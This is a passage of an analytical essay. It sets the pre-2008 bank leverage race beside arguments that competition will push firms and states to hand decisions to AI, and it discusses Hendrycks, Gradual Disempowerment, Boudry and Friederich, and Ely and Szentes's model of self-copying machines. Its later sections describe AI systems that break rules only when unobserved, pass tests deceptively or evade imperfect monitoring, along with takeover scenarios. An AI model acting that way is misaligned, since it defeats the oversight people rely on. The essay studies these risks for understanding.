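After the fall, the first bank is still solvent, but the third owes more than it owns. Until asset values fall, however, the third bank earns three times as much for its owners as the first.

It can also grow faster. If the first and third banks started with equal equity and reinvested all their profits, after five good years the third would have 2.3 times the first's equity and 6.9 times its assets. Highly leveraged banks would then make up a much larger share of the industry, even though no bank had failed or changed its strategy.

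Leverage in British and American banking rose from about 4 at the start of the twentieth century to about 20 at its end, according to Haldane's *The contribution of the financial sector*. Counting assets off the balance sheet, average leverage among major global banks was above 50 at the peak of the boom. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, criticised banks for operating with so little capital. It found that, by one measure, leverage at the five major investment banks was as high as 40 by 2007, as quoted in Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*. Citigroup's leverage rose from 18 in 2000 to 32 at the end of 2007. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that own and guarantee mortgages, had combined leverage of 75, according to the Commission figure given in Worth's *Lessons from the fall*. At that level, a loss of about 1.3 per cent of assets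 would use up all the equity.

Unlike European banks, US banks faced a legal limit on simple leverage. Alessandri and Haldane argue that US banks raised their returns by taking on riskier assets instead of borrowing more. These assets included subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. Citigroup's figures suggest that the limit still left some banking groups plenty of room to borrow.

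### The race for return on equity

The return on equity at UK banks averaged less than 10 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and more than 20 per cent after that. Haldane's *Small Lessons from a Big Crisis* (2009) puts it at about 24 per cent in 2007, while his paper with Alessandri puts it at close to 30 per cent just before the crisis. Both papers attribute the final rise entirely to leverage, since the return on the banks' assets was flat or falling.

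Competition reduced banks' return on assets while raising the return on equity they aimed for. A bank with leverage of 20 that earns 1 per cent on its assets earns 20 per cent on its equity. If competition cuts its return on assets to 0.8 per cent, it needs leverage of 25 to earn the same return on equity. Haldane reports that the Bank of England's market contacts described keeping up with other banks as an important influence on decisions. He also found that, among 70 global banks at the end of 2007, those with lower returns on assets tended to have higher leverage, as one would expect if they were all pursuing similar returns on equity.

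This comparison also has a more innocent explanation, because a bank with safe, low-yielding assets can safely borrow more. But the most leveraged major banks later reported the largest write-downs, which suggests that their assets were not so safe.

A falling return on assets did not remove the advantage of leverage. At a return of 1 per cent, ten extra units of leverage add 10 percentage points to the return on equity, and at 0.5 per cent they still add 5. Similarly, in Parvinen and Dieckmann's model, a scarcer resource reduces a consumer's gain from harvesting harder but never makes it a loss. Leverage becomes a disadvantage when asset values fall, but by then a bank may find it hard to reduce its borrowing without selling assets at a loss.

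### Cautious banks and managers

Caution is hard to reward when the danger it avoids is rare. Suppose a cautious bank earns 10 per cent on its equity every year, while a bolder one earns 15 per cent but has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing everything. If both reinvest all their profits, the cautious bank turns 100 into 259 in ten years. The bolder bank averages only 242, but it has a 60 per cent chance of surviving the ten years, and if it does, it has 405 and looks much better to investors. If many banks take the same gamble on a single event, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of them has failed after ten years. Their rivals will then have seen the gamble only succeed, which gives them a reason to copy it.

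The US insurer AIG made this kind of bet. It is believed to have sold about $1 trillion of protection against defaults, which brought in steady premiums as long as few borrowers defaulted. Its capital markets business reported operating income of $2.3 billion for 2003 to 2006 and operating losses of around $40 billion in 2008.

Haldane's evidence suggests that many banks with low returns responded by borrowing more. Caution may therefore have disappeared mainly because cautious banks changed their policy. The evidence does not show how many banks stayed cautious, or how often their managers lost investors, staff or their own jobs.

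Pay gave managers a reason to take risks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that pay systems, from the boardroom to the mortgage broker, too often rewarded quick deals and large bets without enough regard for later losses. It also found that Fannie Mae took on more risky loans as the housing market was peaking, to gain market share, profits and bonuses. Guerdon Associates' *Major central banker says that banks should not link pay to equity return* reports that the heads of the seven largest US banks earned about 100 times the median household income in 1989 and more than 500 times in 2007.

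Reputation also mattered. Alessandri and Haldane quote Keynes's remark that when a sound banker is ruined, he is ruined in a conventional way along with his fellows, so that nobody can really blame him. A manager who stayed out of the boom could be blamed if it continued.

Capital and staff did move towards high returns, but mostly before the final boom, at least in the UK. ConservativeHome's *The banking boom was as bad as the banking bust* (2012) quotes Haldane on the "great sucking sound" as people and money went into banking. By his own figures, finance's share of UK workers rose by about half between 1977 and 1990, and its share of physical capital went from 4 to 12 per cent. Both shares then drifted down after 2000, while leverage was rising fast. The figures cover finance as a whole, so they don't rule out a movement from cautious banks to ones that took more risk.

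### How the losses spread

When the US housing bubble burst, mortgage securities around the world lost value. Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, failed in September 2008, AIG came close to collapse, and lenders stopped trusting one another. *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011) used ideas from ecology to explain why a few failures could endanger the whole system. Robert May, an Oxford ecologist, had shown in the 1970s that a community of species can become unstable as it becomes more complex, even if each species would be stable alone. A large random community in which each species has m links of average strength a becomes unstable when ma² exceeds 1. If the average strength is 0.5, a community with three links per species is stable (ma² = 0.75), but one with five is unstable (ma² = 1.25).

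Haldane and May describe banks as a network in which losses can spread through loans. Suppose each bank has equity of 4 and assets of 100, of which 80 are outside the banking system and 20 are loans to other banks, and has itself borrowed 20 from other banks. If one bank loses 20 of its outside assets, its equity covers 4 and the remaining 16 falls on the banks that lent to it, assuming they bear losses before depositors do. Two equal lenders would each lose 8 and fail, while eight would each lose 2 and survive. More links therefore dilute this kind of shock, but if the shock is large enough to overwhelm the lenders, more links cause more banks to fail.

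Haldane and May think falling asset prices were almost certainly more important. A failing bank sells its assets quickly, which lowers the value of the same assets at other banks. A bank whose equity is 4 per cent of its assets becomes insolvent if those assets lose 5 per cent of their value, even if it never lent to the failing bank. Prices fall further as more banks fail.

Losses can also spread when banks stop lending. A bank that fears a shortage of cash calls in its loans to other banks, which then have to call in theirs. This was especially dangerous for Bear Stearns, an investment bank that relied on large loans it had to renew every day.

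The banking system had also become less diverse, as banks came to rely on similar funding, similar assets and the same risk models. Haldane and May illustrate the danger with several types of asset, each with the same small, independent chance of ruining a bank that holds nothing else. With five banks, five assets and a 10 per cent chance of ruin, the chance that all five banks fail is 1 in 100,000 if each holds a different asset. If every bank instead spreads its money equally over all five assets, this lowers each bank's chance of failing from 10 per cent to 26 in 100,000, by their formula. But the banks are then identical and fail together, so a total collapse is 26 times as likely.

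These models are deliberately simple, and applying ecology to banking policy drew criticism. In Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets*, the physicist Neil Johnson asked whether anyone would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747. The economist Thomas Lux was more sympathetic and thought research on banking risk had to draw on what was already known about networks.

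The more important limitation for the comparison with evolutionary suicide is that Haldane and May mostly explain how a fragile system breaks down, rather than how fragile banks became common. They mention selection, but describe it as often "survival of the fattest rather than the fittest", and point out that governments had shaped the industry by protecting banks considered too big to fail.

### Incentives that need no competition

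Limited liability can make risk attractive to a bank's owners even if the bank has no rivals. Suppose a bank with assets of 100 makes a bet that is equally likely to raise or lower their value by 10. At leverage of 10, the owners have invested 10, so they gain 10 or lose 10 and break even on average. At leverage of 30, they have invested only 3.3, so they gain 10 or lose 3.3, and someone else bears the other 6.7 of the loss. The bet now earns the owners 3.3 on average.

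Lenders would normally demand higher interest from such a bank, but they have less reason to if the state insures deposits or they expect a rescue. Before the crisis, many market participants assumed that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were too big to fail, according to the Commission's staff report *Governmental Rescues of "Too-Big-to-Fail" Financial Institutions* (2010). Haldane found that larger banks tended, if anything, to hold less capital relative to their assets, and named expected government support as one possible reason.

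There is some historical evidence for this explanation. When many US banks failed, their shareholders once owed a further sum on top of what they had paid for their shares. Alessandri and Haldane cite research suggesting that this "double liability" restrained risk-taking. The banks still had competitors, so competition alone did not make recklessness inevitable.

Weak supervision may have mattered too. The Commission's majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that regulators had ample powers they chose not to use. Three dissenting members, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, pointed out that similar firms had failed in Europe, many under stricter rules, and argued for causes common to Europe and the United States. Both had competition for returns, but both also had easy credit and large state safety nets, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of selection.

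Rising leverage alone is therefore weak evidence of selection. The race for return on equity is better evidence, because it explains why a bank's managers might borrow more than they would have if their rivals had been more cautious. Even in that race, borrowing seems to have risen mostly because people watched their competitors and responded, not because cautious banks were removed.

### Rescue from outside

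Governments and central banks in the UK, the US and the euro area offered support worth more than $14 trillion, almost a quarter of the world's annual output. Much of it was guarantees and insurance, so the total is not the amount they spent. Like an experimenter adding sugar to a collapsing yeast culture, the rescuers were not competing with the banks for returns, and they could tax, borrow and create money when private lenders had withdrawn.

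But the banks' troubles affected the governments that rescued them. By late 2009, insurance against default cost more for some G7 governments than for McDonald's. The prospect of rescue may also have helped cause the problem, because banks that expect help have more reason to take risks. Alessandri and Haldane call this cycle a "doom loop", in which each rescue encourages larger bets and makes the next crisis more expensive. Yeast cannot anticipate a rescue, so the prospect of an experimenter adding sugar does not change its behavior.

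Banking survived with this support. UK bank shares were down by more than 80 per cent at their low point in March 2009, but payment systems kept working throughout, and some banks had begun to repay their support by May. Evolutionary collapse is the closest biological parallel, but a loose one, because outsiders repaired the damage. Many of the people harmed had never competed for returns on equity. About four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure by the time the Commission reported.

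Cautious banks did not take over the industry after the crash, because rescues kept highly leveraged banks alive and hurried mergers made some of the largest even larger. The five biggest held about 16 per cent of global banking assets in 2008, twice their share ten years earlier. New rules were needed to restrain banks, and by late 2009 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, was working on a limit on leverage.

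## The argument that competition will favour handing decisions to AI

Before 2008, banks raised their leverage largely because their rivals did. Some writers expect firms and states to hand decisions to AI for much the same reason. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection would act on AI systems and make the most successful ones dangerous to people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the economy and the state even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

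### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: the members of a population differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some types spread faster than others. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reject Hendrycks's conclusion but praise him for using an exact definition.

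AI systems seem to meet all three conditions. Companies, armies and private users adapt them to different tasks and give them different rules. Developers build new models from the data, designs and code of old ones, and copy what works for their competitors. Customers adopt some systems and abandon others. No system has to reproduce itself for this to happen. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Google's Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft's current browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

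Hendrycks points out that car designs and musical genres also meet the conditions, so the argument needs further premises to show that AI is dangerous. One premise is about how users behave. A firm that starts using AI checks its output carefully at first. After months without a serious mistake, it drops the checks to save money. Later it replaces detailed instructions with open-ended goals, and may let the system spend money or hire and fire staff. Firms that refuse to go along lose business to those that do.

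The other premise is that a trait can help an AI system spread without helping people. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. A system that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. A system that a firm has built into its daily operations is more likely to be running in ten years than one the firm can easily switch off. Hendrycks calls all such traits selfish, whether or not the system intends anything by them.

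The two premises are independent. Firms could hand every decision to perfectly obedient systems, or they could end up with deceptive systems that make only minor decisions. Much of the criticism of Hendrycks concerns the premise about selfish traits, but the comparison with evolutionary suicide depends mainly on the premise about users.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence the economy and the state in two ways. People steer both deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions cannot function without them. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending, much of it funded by wages, makes up about 70 per cent. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate.

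This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. The closest example of a society without it that Kulveit and colleagues give is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources instead of taxing its citizens, and so can give them less attention. A state that taxed mainly AI profits might be in the same position.

Competition would remove the need for people, because firms and states that insist on strict human oversight may fall behind their rivals. An employer can copy an AI system in moments but needs years to train a person. Employing a person also brings taxes and safety rules that do not apply to the system. If people expect a machine to do a job soon, fewer of them will learn it, which also gives employers more reason to use the machine.

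Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which households spend 70, including 40 on food, housing and energy. AI raises output to 1,000, and households now spend 100. They are better off, but their spending directs only 10 per cent of the economy, down from 70. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Now suppose AI-run firms also bid up the price of land and energy until the same necessities cost 120. Households can no longer afford them, even though the economy is ten times as large. This is absolute disempowerment, and it could end in human extinction.

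The argument is about incentives and has little direct evidence, because no economy has gone through such a change. Its strongest part is its account of why institutions have served people. It is weaker on how fast the change would happen and how many tasks people would keep.

### The same process in biological terms

The following table sets the argument beside the field of tall plants.

| | Field of plants | Firms and states |
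|---|---|---|
| Who competes | Plants in one field | Firms in a market, or rival states |
| Trait | Height | Delegation |
| How the trait spreads | Taller plants leave more offspring | Delegating firms grow, and others copy them |
| Advantage over rivals | More light | Lower costs and faster decisions |
| Shared condition it damages | Light, and enough plants to attract pollinators | People's ability to correct mistakes, or their earnings and political influence |
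| Boundary | Between heights 3 and 4 | Unknown |
| Who dies | The plants | Disputed |

In the field, a plant gains from growing a step taller whether its neighbours are short or tall. It is less certain that delegating to AI benefits a competitor whatever its rivals do. Hendrycks imagines a war in which commanders see a 10 per cent risk of losing control of their AI weapons if they give them more freedom, but are sure to lose the war if they hold back and the enemy does not. They will take the risk unless losing control is at least ten times as bad as losing the war. If both sides take it and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 19 per cent.

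But the example covers only an enemy that has already delegated. Against an enemy that has not, a government might still want to go first to gain an advantage, as a tall plant does among shorter ones. Or it might prefer that neither side delegates, and delegate only out of fear that the enemy will. In that case, a promise that each side could verify would be enough to stop the race, because neither would want to break it.

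The incentive to go first is easier to see for firms, since lower costs give a firm an advantage even if no competitor has cut its own. But the incentive exists only if the systems are good enough, because a firm whose unchecked system makes expensive mistakes will lose to one that kept its reviewers.

The boundary is the least developed part of the comparison. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, but they describe a drift without identifying a particular threshold. Their argument suggests a few places where one might lie. A firm might want to take decisions back when nobody is left who knows how to make them. Machines might do all the work of a government's police and army, so that it no longer matters whether officers would refuse an order.

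Wages could also fall abruptly. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, AI takes over a growing share of tasks until none is left for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before the last tasks have gone. Someone who watched only wages would not see the collapse coming, much as someone who counted only the consumers in Parvinen and Dieckmann's model would see them increase and miss the decline in their food. The projection illustrates a possible path and is not fitted to data.

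### Suicide or murder

Suppose many firms and governments rely on AI systems that few people understand. A chain of errors then shuts down power, payments and food supplies, or starts a war that nobody wanted, and the firms and governments perish along with everyone else. This has the structure of evolutionary suicide if delegation spread because it helped each competitor, and if more cautious competitors would have survived.

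In the future that most worries Kulveit and colleagues, firms' output and profits may grow even as people lose their earnings, their influence and perhaps their means of survival. This is closer to evolutionary murder than to evolutionary suicide, because the competitors change and a different population suffers. The parallel is only approximate, since a predator and its prey are separate species, whereas firms have human owners and staff, some of whom might do well for a long time.

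Firms also need customers, which could restrain the process. People who lose their wages buy less, so the firms that sell to them suffer too. But firms could sell more to one another, to governments or to a few rich owners. These buyers would be like the other food in Vitale and Kisdi's model, where prey could cross a fold and die out only if their predators had something else to eat. Kulveit and colleagues expect that most economic activity might eventually serve the operations of AI systems.

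Whether ruin can be gradual also depends on whether it is suicide or murder. In the formal models, a population that dwindles smoothly towards zero usually cannot be driving itself extinct, because rivalry weakens as its members become scarce. Rivalry need not weaken when the competitors thrive and someone else declines. Competition among firms could stay as intense as ever while people's share of income fell by a percentage point a year, so gradual disempowerment is possible as murder even where the models would rule it out as suicide.

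If the AI systems themselves became selfish and displaced everyone, the event could count as both evolutionary suicide, because the firms would have caused their own end by delegating, and evolutionary murder, because the evolution of AI would have killed them. Relative disempowerment fits neither term, because people can lose control without dying or even becoming poorer, and the biological models have no variable for control.

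Firms have a selfish reason to support a limit on delegation if they expect to be destroyed, but not if they expect to survive. In the second case, pressure for a limit would have to come from the people at risk, who may be losing the political influence they need to get one.

### Are people breeding AI or letting it run wild?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. People have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient, and an aggressive dog often leaves no puppies because its owners kill it or keep it from mating. Blind selection makes animals selfish, but when people choose the parents, the result depends on what those people want. They argue that Hendrycks uses a definition of selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for selection in the wild.

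They count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. They wrote at the time of GPT-4 that people fully controlled which AI systems were developed, approved and released. Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs, and an army might select an AI system for how well it kills. People can also breed things without understanding them. Farmers improved crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes, although some of their potatoes turned out to be poisonous.

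Hendrycks had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that people choosing an AI system in a competitive market mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices pass on competitive pressure rather than replace it.

Modern wheat stays short because the farmer owns the whole field and wants the largest total harvest. If each plant had its own farmer, who earned money only from that plant, each would choose a taller variety than the neighbours' and the field would become as wasteful as a wild one. This would happen even though all the farmers were intelligent breeders with full control over reproduction. A firm that chooses an AI system is like the farmer with one plant, because it profits from its own results and bears only part of any damage to the public.

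Boudry and Friederich recognise that competition can produce results nobody intended, but they point to other dangerous technologies that became safer under competition. Flying became safer while airlines competed. An airline that neglects safety can lose its reputation and passengers, and the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, despite early predictions that competition would weaken its safety standards.

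These cases show that competition can reward caution if customers care about safety or the law makes firms pay for the harm they do. Suppose human review costs a firm £5 per decision and prevents an error that would otherwise occur once in 1,000 decisions and cause £20,000 of damage, an average of £20 per decision. Review is therefore worthwhile for society. But if the firm would have to pay only 10 per cent of the damage, dropping the review saves it £5 and costs it £2, whereas if it would have to pay half, dropping the review costs it £10. The firm gains from dropping the review whenever it would have to pay less than 25 per cent of the damage.

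Airlines are well above such a line because passengers notice crashes and courts can identify the airline responsible. The harm described in *Gradual Disempowerment* is harder to assign. Someone who gets cheaper insurance from an automated company does not see the slight loss of human influence that comes with it, and no court could divide that loss among thousands of firms. A firm also cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the firm is worth, so large disasters affect its incentives in the same way that limited liability affected those of bank owners.

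Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI will be harder to regulate than reactors, which fail in a few well-understood ways, but they see no reason why this should make AI selfish. They may be right, but obedient AI can also be part of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Deception is a more direct threat to domestication. A system that knows how people select it might behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Hendrycks compares this with human societies, which have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it. He says this is partly because aggressive people restrain themselves when they might be caught. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system that hides its selfish aims must already have them, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness comes from.

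The reply is partly right, but selection needs only a few systems with the trait to begin with. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 candidate systems break rules openly and ten break them only when nobody is checking. A test that removes the first 100 leaves 900 systems and raises the share that break rules secretly from 1 to 1.1 per cent, so the test alone hardly makes secret rule-breaking more common. It would spread further only if the systems that break rules secretly also performed better in use or had more influence over their successors.

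### The exchange in 2026

The dispute became more specific in April 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published an article on evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, a post on the blog prior probability, explains the term as AI that can copy itself without help, pass on traits and undergo some form of natural selection. Müller and colleagues distinguish breeding, where people decide which systems multiply, from a situation more like an ecosystem, where people do not. They warn that such AI could become dangerous long before it was superintelligent. In their abstract, excerpted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they call for regulation to avoid a harmful arms race between people and evolving systems.

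Boudry replied in May, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that selection of some kind is not enough to make AI selfish or dangerous, because the result depends on the pressures at work and who controls reproduction. He noted that Müller and colleagues had drawn much the same distinction as he and Friederich. PNAS published a condensed version of his case in July, under a title that calls evolvable AI "not yet a Darwinian threat". Boudry says in *What Does AI Want?* that it appeared with a short reply from the original team.

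Both sides therefore agree that AI which reproduces outside human control would be a serious danger. Boudry and Friederich had already said so, because a population that competed freely for computing power and money would evolve as wild animals do. The two sides disagree mainly about how close this is and how firmly people will stay in control. Boudry and Friederich's argument weakens as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, unless people continue to decide which successors to use. They add that intelligent systems might also escape blind selection by planning their own improvement. But many rivals that each planned would still compete with one another, as the example of the farmers with one plant each shows.

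Even complete human control over the breeding of AI would not settle whether competition favours delegating decisions to it. Firms and governments do the delegating, and the practice can spread among them however tame the systems are.

### What foresight can change

The biggest difference between the biological cases and AI is that company directors can read about the danger and governments can pass laws against it, whereas a microbe cannot foresee that its cheating will destroy the culture. Hendrycks relies on this difference himself. He points to treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and urges companies and countries to cooperate so closely that the competitive pressure disappears. Agreements change the incentives, because a firm loses no business by keeping human review if every other firm must keep it too.

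Foresight helps less if nobody knows where the boundary is. Fishing fleets can agree on a catch limit because biologists can estimate how many fish remain. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measurements for AI: its share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions it makes. These would show whether delegation was increasing, but not where the boundary is.

The competitors can also influence the people who make the rules. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of those profits on lobbying and influencing public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades, and to have more to spend as their profits grow. This differs from the field of plants, where a tall plant takes its neighbours' light but cannot change the farmer's plans.

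Some remedies could create a new weakness. If AI takes most jobs, a government can tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income. This would solve the immediate problem of lost earnings, but the government would then depend less on its citizens while they depended more on it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden from one institution to another. People would need some other way to influence the government, though that does not make the payments a mistake.

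Foresight can even speed up the race towards danger. A plant gains nothing from height until it has grown, but a firm may delegate to AI before doing so gives it any advantage, because it expects its rivals to delegate. Similarly, a student may abandon a profession because of a forecast. The prospect of rescue also drew banks towards danger before 2008.

Being able to foresee a danger makes a remedy possible but does not make it likely. Whether a remedy is adopted depends largely on whether the parties can check one another's behaviour and whether those who would suffer can still influence the rules.

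### Only one world

In biology, selection among groups can hold a ruinous trait in check, but only if there are many separate populations. Kulveit and colleagues think something similar has limited the damage from harmful cultures. Communities with badly self-destructive beliefs or customs tended to fail and be replaced by their neighbours. This protection was imperfect, but it worked because harmful ideas could spread only through living people. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could keep such ideas going after the communities that held them have declined.

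The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that much of this protection has already gone. Three hundred years ago, he writes, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease quickly removed those that went wrong. Peasant cultures then merged into a few hundred national ones, and later largely into a single culture shared by the world's elites, so that cultures now hardly ever die. Hanson is concerned mainly with falling birth rates and other social trends, and his post offers few measurements. The single culture is an exaggeration if taken literally, because countries still differ widely in their laws and politics.

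Hanson's distinction between business practices and shared norms is still useful here. Business practices vary from firm to firm, and competition among them is as strong as ever. Shared norms are hard for any one person or firm to change, and little selection now acts on them. Delegation is a business practice, while a rule that limits it is a shared norm. If Hanson is right, delegation can evolve quickly, but societies with a better rule have little chance to replace those with a worse one.

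Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, uses an equation that makes the role of separate groups explicit. The geneticist George Price devised it to divide evolutionary change into selection between groups and selection within them. Applied to caution among firms, with countries as the groups, it becomes

average growth × change in average caution = B + I.

B is the covariance between a country's growth and the average caution of its firms. It is positive if countries with more cautious firms grow faster. I is the covariance between a firm's growth and its caution within a country, averaged over all countries. It is negative if delegating firms outgrow cautious firms in the same country.

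Suppose two countries have 100 firms each. In one, 80 firms are cautious and the number of firms grows by 30 per cent. In the other, only 20 are cautious, and the number shrinks by 10 per cent because unchecked systems keep disrupting trade. In both, a delegating firm's growth factor is 0.25 higher than a cautious firm's. B is +0.06 and I is −0.04. Their sum is positive, so the overall share of cautious firms rises from 50 to about 52 per cent. If all 200 firms instead belong to one economy with the same average growth, B is zero because there is no other economy to compare it with. I is −0.0625, and the cautious share falls to 44 per cent.

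Having separate countries does not guarantee that B is positive. If delegation helps a state to win wars or attract investment, the more cautious countries fall behind and both terms favour delegation. Harré notes that competition between groups often favours cooperation, but this cooperation is within each group and may make it better at defeating others. Having several rival states would protect the world only if those that delegated too much failed early and without harming the rest. Financial losses spread across borders in 2008, and the effects of a widely used AI system failing might too.

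Rules can still change I, even in a single economy. If a fine or a licence condition took away the extra 0.25 of growth that delegating firms get, I would be zero and delegation would stop spreading. Harré regards institutional rules and sanctions as ways of aligning individual success with the group's. He also extends the equation to organisations that contain both people and AI systems, with separate terms for selection among the people, selection among the systems, and the effects of each on the other. A company could thus favour good sense when promoting managers but favour other traits when choosing software.

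We also have only one world, so we cannot learn by watching another one fail. Investigators could study the banking crisis afterwards because banking had survived it. A global and permanent loss of control may leave no such opportunity. Smaller failures can supply some of the missing evidence if they happen in one company or industry while others still use human judgement. If a hospital drops human review and does badly, other hospitals can learn from it, provided they still have the staff to review decisions themselves.

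## Markets that select among AI systems

Hospitals can learn from one another's failures only if they can see what went wrong. In the economic model in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), the outcome also depends on how much buyers can see. Economists normally expect prices in a competitive market to steer even self-interested firms towards producing what people want. Ely and Szentes asked whether prices still do this when firms use AI systems that help to make more AI systems.

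### Machines that make machines

The firms in the model need hardware and electricity to produce anything. They can produce either consumption goods, which stand for everything people want, or new hardware. Hardware lasts for only one generation, so some of the output has to replace it. The supply of electricity is fixed. People own the firms and the electricity, and spend their income on consumption goods.

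Each firm runs one unit of hardware and decides how much electricity to give it. The AI installed on the hardware then makes up to a fixed number, h, of new units, copies its own software onto them, and uses any remaining capacity to produce consumption goods. Ely and Szentes call a unit of hardware with its software a machine. A machine with h = 1 replaces itself before producing consumption goods, while one with h = 1.1 leaves 1.1 copies of itself if it has enough electricity. Robots that build robots would fit this description literally, but Ely and Szentes also mean it to cover AI used to train new AI.

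Suppose H machines share 100 units of electricity and together produce 400H/(H + 100) units of output. These invented numbers give:

| Machines | Total output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 150 | 240 | 150 | 90 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines. Each machine then gets 1 unit of electricity and produces 2 units of output: one copy of itself and one consumption good. Electricity costs 1 per unit, because that is what an extra unit would add to a firm's output. A firm earns 1 from its consumption good, spends 1 on electricity, and recovers the price of its machine by selling the copy. It makes no profit, as economists expect when new firms can freely enter a market.

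### When all machines look the same

Suppose a copying error produces a mutant with h = 1.1, and nobody can tell it from the other machines. Its owner gives it the usual electricity, and it makes 1.1 copies and 0.9 consumption goods. Other firms buy the copies at the normal price and use them. The mutant's descendants increase by 10 per cent a generation while the ordinary machines only replace themselves, so the arrangement that is best for people does not last.

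Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium stable if no small group of altered machines can outgrow the existing ones. They prove that when machines are indistinguishable, the only stable equilibrium is one in which machines make only machines. In the example, that equilibrium has 300 machines, each with a third of a unit of electricity and an output of 1. A mutant can't spread there because no machine has enough electricity to make more than one copy.

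They compare only these resting points, but a small error could lead from one to the other. If all the machines have h = 1.1 and always share the electricity equally, people get 90 consumption goods at first, about 3 after ten generations and none after eleven. Total output rises from 200 to 296 over the same period. The machines multiply as long as each produces more than one unit, and by the time they stop, replacing them uses all the output.

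### How transparency can stop the mutant

If buyers can recognise every type of machine, each type can have its own price. Ely and Szentes show that every equilibrium is then efficient, and that at least one is stable. The price of the mutants makes the difference:

- If mutants cost 1, like ordinary machines, a firm with a mutant spends 2 on the machine and its electricity. It sells 1.1 copies for 1.1 and 0.9 consumption goods for 0.9, so it breaks even. It has no reason to stop, and the mutants spread.
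- If mutants are worth nothing, the firm gets the machine free and spends 1 on electricity. But it can't sell the copies, and the consumption goods bring in only 0.9. It does better to leave the machine unplugged, so the mutants die out.

Transparency is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because buyers must also refuse to pay for machines that mostly make more machines. Ely and Szentes show that prices reflecting this refusal are consistent with equilibrium, but not that a market would arrive at them. Nobody trades mutant machines in the efficient equilibrium, so nothing in that equilibrium determines their price.

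Perfect transparency is unrealistic, and Ely and Szentes are mainly interested in what happens without it. They assume that buyers see roughly how many copies the seller's machine made, with an error of at most a in either direction. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so it gives readings between 1 − a and 1 + a. A mutant reveals itself only if its reading is above 1 + a. Even if buyers then scrap all its copies, its descendants multiply in each generation by

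h × G(1 + a − h),

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. The formula multiplies the number of copies by the chance that they pass as normal.

For example, suppose a is 0.1 and the chance of an error falls linearly with its size, reaching zero at the limits.

| Copies made by the mutant (h) | Chance of detection | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.1% | +0.4% |
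| 1.01 | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 1.02 | 2% | −0.04% |
| 1.10 | 50% | −45% |

Buyers easily eliminate a mutant that makes 10 per cent too many copies. But halving the excess cuts the chance of detection to a quarter, so a mutant with a small enough excess always gains more from its extra copies than it loses through detection. More accurate readings only reduce how large that excess can be. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless transparency is perfect, the only stable equilibrium leaves people with nothing.

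The theorem does not specify how fast the mutants spread, which makes it less alarming than it sounds. At 0.5 per cent a generation, a mutant that starts as one machine in 1,000 needs about 1,400 generations to make up half of them. If the readings are ten times as accurate, the fastest-growing mutant needs about 140,000 generations. If a generation of factory robots lasts a year, people would have plenty of time to replace the software, an option the model leaves out. If software copies itself every hour, 1,400 generations take about two months and 140,000 take 16 years.

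The proof also assumes a distribution of errors in which those close to the limit are extremely rare, which is why slight mutants nearly always escape detection. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 is equally likely, buyers detect 5 per cent of mutants with h = 1.01, and the mutant's descendants decline by 4 per cent a generation. Slighter mutants decline too. Imperfect monitoring can therefore be good enough, although people often summarise the theorem as if it never were.

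In the model, however, the readings are noisy, but machines cannot manipulate them. A machine that could make its own readings look normal would be harder to stop.

### Objections and alternatives

Marginal Revolution's blog post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) welcomed an earlier draft of the paper for finally putting some of these fears into a model, but raised several objections. One is that costs may rise as machines multiply, making it harder for them to keep reproducing. Rising costs would limit the number of machines, but it isn't clear that this would help people. In the model, machines stop multiplying when each can make only one copy, and by then copying takes all the output, however many machines there are.

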